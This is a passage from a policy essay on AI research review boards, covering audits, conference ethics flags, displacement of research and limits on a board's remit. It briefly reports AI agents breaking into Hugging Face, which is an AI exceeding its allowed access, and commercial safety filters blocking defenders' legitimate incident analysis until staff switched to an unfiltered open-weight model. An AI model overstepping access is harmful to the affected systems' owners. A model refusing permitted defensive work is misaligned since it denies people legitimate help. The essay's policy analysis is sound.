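The auditors would need access to logs, code, incident records and staff. Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists and limit how much secret material they see. Employees who recently designed a safeguard would have to wait before auditing it.

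The standard schedule is an annual audit of high-risk areas, but frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. The paper therefore recommends adding quick reviews that take six to eight weeks and considering continuous automated checks. It also suggests auditing the riskiest areas two to four times a year after a serious incident. These proposals are sensible, but they come from practice in other industries, and there is no record yet of whether they make AI developers safer.

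An internal team works for the company it audits, so a regulator should recheck some of its work. Otherwise outsiders may learn only what the company decides to publish. Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### What happens after an ethics flag?

Conferences review papers after researchers have finished most of the work, so their ethics checks are a kind of audit. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether these checks change the research. It studied ICLR, a machine learning conference, because ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews, even for rejected papers.

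At least one reviewer flagged an ethical concern in 2,498 of 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team identified 446 of these that later reappeared in public and compared each new version with the original.

| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the team could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
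| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors had not changed the part of the research that worried the reviewer. In the other 17%, they had made changes such as removing identifying details, adding safety tests or getting an IRB's approval.

The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often conceded part of the criticism while reviewers could still change their scores, then dropped the concession after rejection. Only three of the 25 authors the team invited agreed to an interview, and one of them said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

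The 83% doesn't mean that most authors ignored a real danger, because usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the team didn't test whether that reviewer was right. Some authors were already doing what the reviewer wanted. The sample also leaves out any projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect. But some of the 17% may have changed their research for reasons unrelated to the flag.

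Even so, the pattern suggests that a finding has little effect once the person who made it no longer has power over the work. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier flags, so that an independent ethics reviewer can re-examine the concern. This adds little work because it affects only flagged papers. They also suggest that conferences could require an early ethics submission, before the full paper. That would catch problems while researchers could still fix them, but it would bring back prior review for thousands of harmless projects.

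### Which AI work can wait for an audit?

An audit can replace prior approval when the harm can be repaired or the victims compensated, the developer can afford a fine large enough to deter it, the work leaves records that an auditor can check, and the rules are clear enough for the developer to know when it is breaking them. If the harm would be irreversible and very large, an audit can't replace prior approval even if the other conditions are met.

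| Work | Why | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A linguist tests how well chatbots translate legal terms | Almost nothing can go wrong | Random audit of exemption forms |
| A company tries out a hiring tool on real applicants | It can reconsider or compensate people it wrongly rejected | Audit of the tool's records, more often for companies with past violations |
| A team runs thousands of experiments within an approved hacking program | The limits contain most mistakes, and the computers log every run | Approval of the program, then automated checks of the whole log |
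| A developer wants to release a model with a listed dangerous capability | Nobody can recall the copies | Approval before release |
| A team trains a model to make viruses spread more easily | One theft or leak could be catastrophic | Approval before training, then inspections while the work continues |

Auditing the exemption forms would take relatively little time. If researchers started 20,000 projects a year and auditors spent two hours on each of a random 1,000, the work would take 2,000 hours, a fifth of the reviewing time in the earlier examples. The auditors would compare a researcher's answers with the code, data and computing records. They should draw the sample throughout the year and include projects that are still running, because an error they find in a project's second week may not have caused harm yet.

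In the virus project, an inspector who visits during training can confirm that the model's weights are still on the secure network and that the team is using only the data the board approved. If either check fails, the inspector should be able to stop the training that day.

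## Where does research go when review is strict?

Reviewers can stop only research that the rules cover. Researchers who find the rules too burdensome may redesign a project, run it through an organization without a review board, take it abroad or drop it. In displacement, research moves to people, places or designs that escape review or, in the extreme case, stops.

### To an easier design

According to a comment republished by the blogger Scott Alexander, a surgeon agreed to collect normal skin for a study of melanoma. The samples were three millimeters wide and came from the edge of a cut the surgeon was already making for another operation, so taking them added almost no risk. The review board required a six-page consent form and made the surgeon read it aloud in case a patient couldn't read. Three patients offered to sign but refused to listen past the first page. The surgeon quit after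 one day and from then on worked only with existing records, which are easier to study but can't supply tissue that nobody collected.

That is one anonymous recollection, but Canada offers broader evidence. *The New Brunswick Declaration of Research Ethics* (van den Hoonaard and Tolich, 2014) summarizes studies of master's theses in anthropology and sociology. After national ethics rules were introduced, students changed their topics and methods to suit the boards. Critics had predicted that the amount of social research would fall instead. Participant observation, in which a researcher spends time with a group to learn how it lives, declined abruptly, and many students relied entirely on interviews. In sociology, the share of theses using field work fell from an average of 21% before the rules to 5.5% after 2001.

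The drop is large, but the studies had no comparison group of students who didn't face review boards. Canadian research was also moving toward bigger, better-funded projects, which favor interviews. Review probably caused some of the decline, though nobody can say how much.

### To an organization without a board

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the News Feeds of 689,003 people, showing some users fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. Culture Digitally recounts that users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative ones, and the reverse happened in the other group. Facebook did not tell these users about the experiment before or afterward.

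A Facebook data scientist published the results in 2014 with two coauthors from Cornell University. Cornell's board had decided it didn't need to review the project. The university explained in a statement, reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, that Facebook had run the experiment and that Cornell professor Jeffrey Hancock had seen only the results, not the data. The Cornell researchers had nevertheless joined the initial discussions, analyzed the results and helped write the paper. The journal later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014).

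The case is strong evidence of a gap in review, because a university board would normally have reviewed the experiment if Cornell had run it. It is only weak evidence that strict review pushed the research to Facebook, since the company often tests changes to its product and might have run this test anyway. Nobody has shown that the researchers used the company to avoid Cornell's board.

### To another country

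In 2016, William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University, brought people with herpes to the Caribbean island of St. Kitts and injected them with an experimental vaccine. Neither an American board nor a local one reviewed the trial, according to *Bypassing an IRB Review, Researchers Held Herpes Vaccine Trial on an Island*. Halford worked through a company he had co-founded the year before. KFF Health News reports that the university said the trial was not part of his job, although the university had a financial interest in the patent. The trial therefore avoided review by being run outside the university as well as outside the United States.

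This case is well documented but may be unusual. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, could not think of another case in which American researchers had gone abroad without setting up a board, according to KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*. One reason such cases may be rare is that the FDA won't approve a drug for sale unless an IRB or a foreign equivalent has reviewed its human trials, so a company gains little by going abroad to avoid review, though it may go to save money.

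The best measurements come from a funding restriction. From August 2001 to March 2009, the US government refused to fund research on human embryonic stem cells extracted after the policy began. *Progress in human embryonic stem cell research in the United States* (2015) compared publications on these cells with those in similar fields and found that the policy encouraged research in countries without such restrictions. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) found that American work after 2003 came mainly from elite institutions and from researchers with foreign partners. The comparison with similar fields makes this better evidence than anecdotes, but scientists might respond differently to a review board than to a loss of funding.

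### To nothing at all

Some scientists cut back instead of moving. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells, said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field." Under the funding policy, such work needed private money and a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

Review boards can stop projects even earlier. In 2004, a researcher told an academic mailing list that she had heard doctoral students in Spain describe fascinating studies. She had never considered doing such studies because she knew her IRB would not approve them. She had also steered her students away from topics that seemed unlikely to get quick approval.

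Projects that researchers never propose are the hardest kind of displacement to measure, because they leave no record. Most of the evidence is self-reported, as in the Canadian survey in which 78% of respondents felt deterred. It also can't show whether the lost projects were valuable, dangerous or neither.

### Why the gap is wider in AI

Scott Alexander doubts that the pressures that make medical researchers accept IRBs would work on a company like OpenAI.

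| Source of pressure | Medical researcher | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Federal grants | Most hospitals and universities want them | Pays for most of its own research |
| Drug approval | The FDA requires review of trials | Matters only for medical products |
| Journals | Many want proof of ethics approval | Can post results online or keep them private |
| Employer | Usually requires review, whoever pays | Writes its own policy |

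A rule attached to grants would therefore burden universities and miss the companies with the largest models. If companies ran 30 of the 38 AI projects a year that need full review, and took no grants for them, the rule would reach at most eight. It would also give a university researcher with a dangerous idea another reason to take a job at a company.

A law that binds developers directly, as California's does, closes this gap, but work can still move to individuals and other countries. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safety controls and train it for a particular task. The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. It matched leading American models on two companies' cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.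 On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

Safety filters have already pushed some legitimate work to another model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform's staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

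The obstacle was an automatic filter, not a review board. The switch did no apparent harm, and it kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. Hugging Face added that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. But the episode shows how quickly people can switch when a capable substitute is free to download, and an attacker could have done the same.

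### Outside safety researchers may stop first

People who test other companies' models for dangerous behavior are especially easy to deter because they often need the developer's permission and few have lawyers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have targeted some AI researchers over their work, and that some have been told to redact findings.

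In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a legal safe harbor to protect people who test AI models in good faith. They have since won only partial protection. The Justice Department has a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for finding software flaws, introduced its own safe harbor in January 2026. Companies that adopt its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promise not to sue good-faith researchers and to waive any terms of service that would interfere with their work. The scheme is voluntary, so companies that don't want scrutiny can decline to join.

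New AI laws could make companies more restrictive. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published in August 2026, found that none of the ten bills it examined regulated researchers or gave them a safe harbor. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. Independent researchers, who have no university or company to vouch for them, would probably have the most trouble. The analysis presents this effect as an inference, not an observed result. Connecticut's law partly addresses the problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorized access, which excludes tests the system's owner has allowed.

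Invited evaluators face a milder version of the problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that fear of legal trouble can lead them to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions, and suggests putting a safe harbor in their contracts.

This is good evidence that outside testers have reasons to hold back, but nobody has counted the tests they abandoned. An AI review board could add another reason, since under the form suggested earlier, anyone who tests a model for a listed capability must see a specialist first. A large company can assign someone to the paperwork, while an independent tester might choose another topic and leave a dangerous flaw undiscovered.

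The board could avoid this by giving standing approval to tests of models that are already public. Such tests add little danger because anyone can already use the model. Testers could not make the model more capable, and would have to report dangerous findings privately to the developer and the board. Someone who published working instructions for a weapon would lose the approval.

### Can displacement be a success?

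Some people would welcome a review system that drove research away. One reader of Alexander's blog proposed an IRB for AI as part of a larger effort to slow the development of more capable AI, but acknowledged seven obvious reasons it wouldn't work. If a team abandons a plan to make viruses more transmissible, or loses a year moving it abroad, the delay may be beneficial because it gives other people time to prepare defenses.

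Companies can also use displacement as an excuse for having no rules, but they can always threaten to leave, so the threat alone is little evidence against rules. One professor took a vaccine trial to St. Kitts, and IRBs can still be useful for the many trials that stayed.

A fair test of review compares the risk it prevents where it applies with the risk it adds where work moves. Suppose 20 projects each carry one unit of risk without review, and that review halves the risk of projects that stay and removes the risk of those that researchers drop. The projects that move would have gone ahead at home without review, so only the extra risk created by moving counts against it.

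| Situation | Stay | Dropped | Move | Risk prevented | Risk added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving is easy and doubles a project's risk | 12 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 units safer |
| Moving is easy and triples a project's risk | 12 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 4 units more dangerous |
| Moving is hard and triples a project's risk | 12 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 units safer |

A project might become riskier after a move if the new laboratory has worse security or nobody to report an accident to, or safer if the new team has less computing power or skill. The table also leaves out the value of harmless projects that review drives away, which is another reason to keep them exempt.

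The largest AI projects are the hardest to move. A $140 million training run needs many chips in one place, and an employee who leaves can't easily take the company's unreleased weights. But a researcher can move a small biology model to a rented computer in an afternoon. A board may have more influence over that kind of project through the people who hold the dangerous data, if they refuse to share it without proof of approval.

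### Data that would reveal displacement

The stem cell studies suggest comparing a reviewed field with a similar unreviewed one before and after the rules change. Suppose American teams publish 400 papers a year on listed AI capabilities and 400 in a similar unlisted field. Two years after review begins, they publish 300 a year in the listed field and 440 in the unlisted one. If the listed field had grown at the same rate as the unlisted one, it would have produced 440 papers that year, 140 more than it did.

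Now suppose that in other countries, papers on the listed capabilities rise from 200 to 300, while papers in the similar unlisted field rise from 200 to 220. That is 80 more papers on the listed capabilities than expected, so perhaps 80 of the missing 140 moved abroad. As for the other 60, companies might have kept the research secret, or researchers might have changed topic or never done the work. If some American researchers had switched to the unlisted field, they would have inflated its growth, and 140 would be an overestimate.

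Papers reveal little about companies that don't publish, so a regulator would need other records too:

- For changes of design, the methods and data described in successive drafts of an application.
- For moves between organizations, the later employers of researchers whose projects the board refused or delayed.
- For moves abroad, the location of the computers that developers and their subsidiaries use for large training runs.
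- For abandoned work, the surveys of researchers suggested earlier, extended to independent safety testers.

The board could also follow up every refused or withdrawn application, much as Nishi and colleagues traced rejected conference papers. If the same project reappeared elsewhere, an outside expert could judge whether its safeguards were better or worse.

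## How can a law keep a board's remit from growing?

A board that drives away harmless research has often grown beyond its original purpose. The law that creates an AI board can limit the harms it considers, the projects it covers and the conditions it imposes. IRBs have had some such limits for decades, and their record suggests that limits do little good unless somebody enforces them.

### Harms the board may not consider

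The Common Rule's ban on considering long-range effects, in section 46.111(a)(2), applies only to risks. The same paragraph of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires boards to weigh the importance of the knowledge as a benefit. A board reviewing a study of a new pathogen would therefore consider what doctors might learn from it but ignore the risk that terrorists could use the findings.

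Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* says that no other country prohibits its ethics committees from considering such consequences. The essay still opposes widening the remit of American boards, which it describes as already overburdened.

In practice, the exclusion is weak. Klitzman interviewed the leaders of 34 boards and 12 other members and administrators for *How IRBs View and Make Decisions about Social Risks*. Boards differed in whether they considered social risks and how much weight they gave them. One difficulty is that a risk to a group is also a risk to its members. If a study linked a gene to alcoholism in a small community, employers might discriminate against the participants along with everyone else there. A board could call that a long-range effect or an ordinary risk to participants. Hyman points out that a researcher who thinks the board has chosen wrongly has nobody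 to appeal to.

An AI board can't have the same exclusion, because harm from applying the knowledge gained in research is the main reason to create the board. The law should instead name the long-range harms that count and exclude all others.

A legislature could adapt a definition from California's SB 53. It covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The harm must also come from a single incident of a kind the law lists, such as one involving a biological weapon. Without that restriction, a reviewer could claim authority over a biased mortgage model by arguing that it might cost borrowers $1 billion over several years.

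The law creating an AI board could expressly exclude bias, job losses, offensive output and embarrassment to the institution, which other laws and bodies can deal with. Reviewers might still bring these back in by linking them to a listed harm through a long chain of causes. For example, they might argue that a biased medical chatbot could reduce trust in doctors, which could make a future pandemic worse. To prevent this, the law could limit the board's remit to cases where the project itself would provide an ability that makes a listed harm easier to cause.

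Reviewers can stretch even a precise definition as dangerous applications become rarer. Morris and colleagues describe an experiment in which Levari and other psychologists gave mock review boards invented proposals. As they reduced the share of unethical ones, the reviewers kept flagging about the same percentage of proposals. An AI board might similarly start to see catastrophic risks in ordinary projects once developers stopped proposing reckless ones. The law could include examples of projects that fall inside and outside the definition, and the planted test applications suggested earlier might help reviewers remember what a real danger looks like.

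### Who may change the list?

A closed list of activities limits which projects reach the board, but only if the board can't easily add to it. ARI's plan for federal AI rules would let regulators add new areas of risk but never remove one. This would stop them from dropping an area under pressure from industry, but only Congress could then shorten the list.

One of ARI's five initial areas is "harmful manipulation", which is much vaguer than designing pathogens. That may be tolerable in ARI's plan, which covers only developers that have started a frontier-scale training run and spend at least $100 million a year on training. But a board that reviewed everyone's research and had the same phrase on its list could end up reviewing studies of advertising and political persuasion.

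California left any expansion of its AI law to the legislature. Lawmakers acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Requiring new legislation is slower, but it prevents officials from extending the law to small developers on their own.

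Reducing an AI board's power should be easier than expanding it. The board could remove an activity from its list by publishing its reasons and giving the legislature 60 days' notice, but adding one permanently would require a new law.

### Conditions, reasons and the burden of proof

A board with a fixed list can still expand its remit by demanding more from each project. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarizes a study in which Lidz and colleagues observed 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. They also often asked for changes to the research design, which people usually consider outside an IRB's remit. Yet 21% of the reviews of studies that exceeded minimal risk did not address how to minimize the risk, so completing their main job was evidently not what led the panels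 to make extra demands.

Some conditions that boards ask for increase the risks to participants. In one multi-site study that Hyman cites, twelve sites asked for such conditions, and two of the sites insisted on them.

Morris and colleagues propose the Mudd Code, a set of ten principles for IRBs. Under one of them, a board must label each requirement with the value that justifies it (autonomy, beneficence or justice) and drop any requirement it can't justify. This would expose purely bureaucratic demands, but beneficence is broad enough to justify almost any precaution. An AI board could apply the idea more strictly because its labels would be specific harms. It could require the virus team to keep its model on an isolated network, since that makes theft harder, but not to write a paragraph about the model's energy use.

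The law also has to assign the burden of proof. An IRB may approve a study only if it finds that the study meets every criterion, so doubts count against the researcher. Putting the whole burden on the board instead would be reckless for catastrophic-risk work, because a board can rarely prove that an untried experiment would be disastrous. Dividing the burden would be fairer. The board would have to show that the project is on the list and that each condition it imposes reduces a listed harm. The developer would have to show that its containment works, since it has the network, the logs and the test results.

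Written reasons would let outsiders check whether the board had stayed within its remit. The Mudd Code would go further by opening recorded deliberations to the public and making reviewers sign their comments. But an AI board can't publish a discussion of how to make a virus spread. Signed comments could also encourage defensive decisions, because reviewers would have a personal reason to refuse a project if their names would appear on the approval. The board could instead publish its collective reasons and an annual count of the conditions it imposed for each listed harm.

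Publishing the board's reasons can itself widen its remit. If the board treats past decisions as precedents, one broad reading of "cyber capability" can justify a slightly broader one the next year. The law should therefore state that no decision adds to the list.

### Who should hear an appeal?

Canada's national policy requires institutions to offer researchers an appeal when a board refuses a study. In the United States, the Common Rule gives them a chance to respond, but only to the board that refused.

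Hyman warns against relying on courts as an alternative, citing *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger*, a case about lead paint in Baltimore. Researchers were comparing cheaper ways to reduce lead in apartments, in a neighborhood where 95% of the housing had high levels of lead dust. Several participants sued. The only question before Maryland's highest court was whether the researchers owed participants a general duty of care. The court instead declared the research unethical and illegal, and compared it to the Tuskegee study and Nazi experiments. Taken literally, its opinion would have ended all research on children in Maryland that wasn't meant to treat them. The trial court eventually dismissed the case.

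Hyman is a fierce critic of the decision. Some bioethicists objected to the study because the researchers accepted that families would not get full lead removal. Even if these bioethicists were right, the court went much further than it needed to.

A panel of specialists would understand the research better, but any appeal also gives dangerous projects a second chance at approval. Suppose the board wrongly approves 10% of dangerous projects and refuses 10% of harmless ones. An appeals panel makes independent mistakes at the same rates, and every refused applicant appeals.

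| | Without appeals | With appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless projects refused | 10% | 1% |
| Dangerous projects approved | 10% | 19% |

This is an excellent tradeoff for ordinary research but a poor one for catastrophic-risk work. An AI appeals panel should decide for itself whether a project is on the list and whether a condition relates to a listed harm, but it should overturn the refusal of a listed project only if it can identify a specific error in the board's reasons.

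### Expiry dates and caps

Under a sunset clause, a law or a power expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. ARI's whole plan would expire after nine years. Before then, there would be staggered reviews of how well its parts worked, and GAO would study each one. Supporters would then have to show that the rules were worth keeping, which nobody has had to do for IRBs.

A sunset clause can remove an institution that has grown too much. Congress let the law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, expire in 1999 after critics in both parties complained that the investigations had become too broad and too long. But a sunset clause can also end something useful by accident. In July 2023, a federal program to protect high-risk chemical plants from terrorists lapsed because the Senate didn't renew it in time, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it.

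A short time limit therefore suits the parts of a review system that tend to accumulate. Each question on the AI board's form could expire after three years unless the board showed that the answers had changed some decisions. The core duty to review work on pathogens should last longer, and containment conditions on existing projects should stay in force even if the board ceases to exist.

A cap on the board's budget is less promising. Hyman cites a study of 63 academic medical centers whose boards cost between $171,000 and $4.7 million a year, with a median of $742,000. Since researchers' time mostly falls outside those budgets, a board could double the length of its form and still stay within a cap. A cap on applicants' hours would be better, but it is hard to enforce too. In 1995, Congress set yearly targets for cutting the time Americans spent on federal paperwork, but by 2000 the total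 had risen.

A cap on cases has a more serious flaw, because the first project over the limit might be the dangerous one. The limit would work better as a warning. In the earlier example, specialists saw about 119 projects a year. If the number passed 150, the law could require the board either to propose an activity to remove from its remit or to explain to the legislature why the increase was justified.

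OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, recommends giving the government's AI testing center new responsibilities gradually, each with the staff and money to carry it out. This would help prevent long queues but would not by itself limit growth, since an agency that wants more work can also ask for more money.

### Why would a university stop adding rules?

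A law can limit a board's remit without reducing the review researchers face, because their institutions may add their own. Morris and colleagues cite a 2006 count in which at least 174 American institutions had chosen not to apply the federal rules to research without federal funding. Hyman reports that many institutions that made this choice seemed to keep using IRBs for such research.

IFP has drafted amendments to the Common Rule to stop institutions from repeating an outside board's work. One would forbid "independent or duplicative review by a separate IRB". Another would support researchers' right to choose their board by providing that "conflicting institutional policy alone" is not a good enough reason to refuse their choice.

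The first amendment would still let university officials carry out "further appropriate review" and reject the study, so a university could move its second review to a compliance office that isn't an IRB. IFP says elsewhere that institutions should object only on practical grounds, such as an untrained investigator or a missing safety approval. The clause would be safer if it listed those grounds.

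A ban also leaves the motive for extra review in place. Suppose a university fears losing $100 million in federal funding over a project that goes wrong, and believes that a second review would cut the chance of that loss from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. The review is worth $500 per project to the university. If it costs the university $200 and the researcher $5,000 in delay, the university gains by requiring it, although the total cost is about ten times the benefit. If the government couldn't punish the university for accepting the board's decision, the university would have no reason to spend even the $200.

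IFP would provide this protection by making the reviewing board responsible for the ethical decision and the institution responsible mainly for how its researchers carried out the study. IFP argues that local review offers little legal protection anyway, because lawsuits almost always arise from mistakes in carrying out research. The lead paint case is an exception, because the court criticized the study's design. Reliance agreements already divide responsibility in much the same way, yet many hospitals still repeat the review. Universities may therefore need a clear promise from the regulator as well as a contract.

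An AI law could protect an institution from being fined or losing funding for not reviewing a project a second time. The institution would still be responsible for its own failures, such as leaving a secure server room unlocked, and would have to report any danger it discovered. If it added its own approval stage for a project, it would lose the protection for that project.

Developers should still face lawsuits. ARI would give developers no immunity for passing an examination, and OpenAI's blueprint also opposes "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms, though that wording leaves room for narrower ones. A university that hosts an experiment can reasonably rely on the board, but the company that designed the experiment knows more about its danger than the board does.

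### Should a board answer for being too strict?

Software companies have a similar conflict between people who want to release new features and people who want to prevent crashes. A reader's comment republished by Scott Alexander describes Google's solution, the error budget. A committee decides how much failure is acceptable, and the reliability team must explain too few failures as well as too many. A service that must work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A team that uses only two of those minutes is probably releasing improvements too slowly.

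An error budget could cover the board's mistakes about harmless projects. Suppose outside testers send the board 20 harmless applications a year, and it is allowed to block two. If it blocks more, it can't add any questions or types of condition until its record improves. The planted dangerous applications would have a separate limit on misses. An error budget wouldn't work for catastrophes themselves, because no legislature would set an acceptable number per year, and a catastrophe can't be undone in minutes, as a bad software release often can.

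With only 20 tests, a board that wrongly blocked 10% of harmless projects on average would exceed its budget by chance in about one year out of three, so the testers should combine several years of results before drawing a firm conclusion.

### What if the danger changes faster than the law?

The strongest objection to all these limits is that AI changes much faster than legislation. A list that was sensible in January might omit the most dangerous kind of experiment by December. Congress had not passed a major AI safety law by mid-September 2026, when *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterm elections as essentially gone. OpenAI's blueprint calls for an agency that can take on new responsibilities as risks emerge. But that agency would only test models and recommend safeguards, and flexibility is more dangerous in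 a board that can forbid research.

Methods of causing harm change faster than the harms themselves. Mass death from a pandemic will still be on the list in ten years, even if nobody can predict which experiments might contribute to it. The law could therefore give the board an emergency power to add activities that might cause a listed harm, but not new kinds of harm. The board would publish its evidence, with dangerous details removed, and each addition would lapse after 180 days unless the legislature confirmed it.

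This rule has clear advantages over both a fixed list and an unlimited power to add, except when the legislature is deadlocked:

| Situation | Only the legislature can add | The board can add permanently | The board's addition lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger, and the legislature acts within 180 days | No review until it acts | Immediate review | Immediate review, then confirmation |
| Real danger, but the legislature is deadlocked | No review | Immediate review | Review for only 180 days |
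| False alarm | No cost | Cost continues indefinitely | Cost ends after 180 days |

American drug law offers a partial test. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily put chemical relatives of fentanyl under the strictest controls. The order would have expired after two years, but Congress kept extending it and made the controls permanent only in July 2025. The government could act quickly, and Congress had to revisit the question several times. But the temporary controls lasted more than seven years, while scientists complained that they hindered research on these chemicals, including possible overdose treatments.

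Confirmation can also become automatic. During the COVID pandemic, British ministers could make emergency health rules that lapsed after 28 days unless Parliament approved them. Parliament never rejected any of them, and it sometimes debated rules that ministers had already replaced.

Letting a necessary addition lapse could cost far more than keeping an unnecessary one. Suppose an addition covers 50 projects a year and delays each at a cost of $50,000. If the addition were unnecessary, keeping it would cost $2.5 million a year. But if 1 in 100 of those projects could do $10 billion of harm, and review prevented half of it, letting the addition lapse would cost about $2.5 billion a year.

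An addition should therefore not lapse because a committee never scheduled a vote. The law could guarantee a vote in each chamber by day 150. In the United States, confirmation would also need the president's signature, so deadlock would still be possible. In that case, the appeals panel could allow one more 180-day period if the board produced new evidence. After that, the addition would end, and the board could not restore it on the same facts.

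A real danger could still go without review if a legislature stayed deadlocked for a year. Emergency orders against individual projects, like those the FRONTIER Act would allow for frontier models, could stop some of the worst experiments in the meantime. But officials would have to learn of an experiment in time, which is harder when nobody has to submit it for review.
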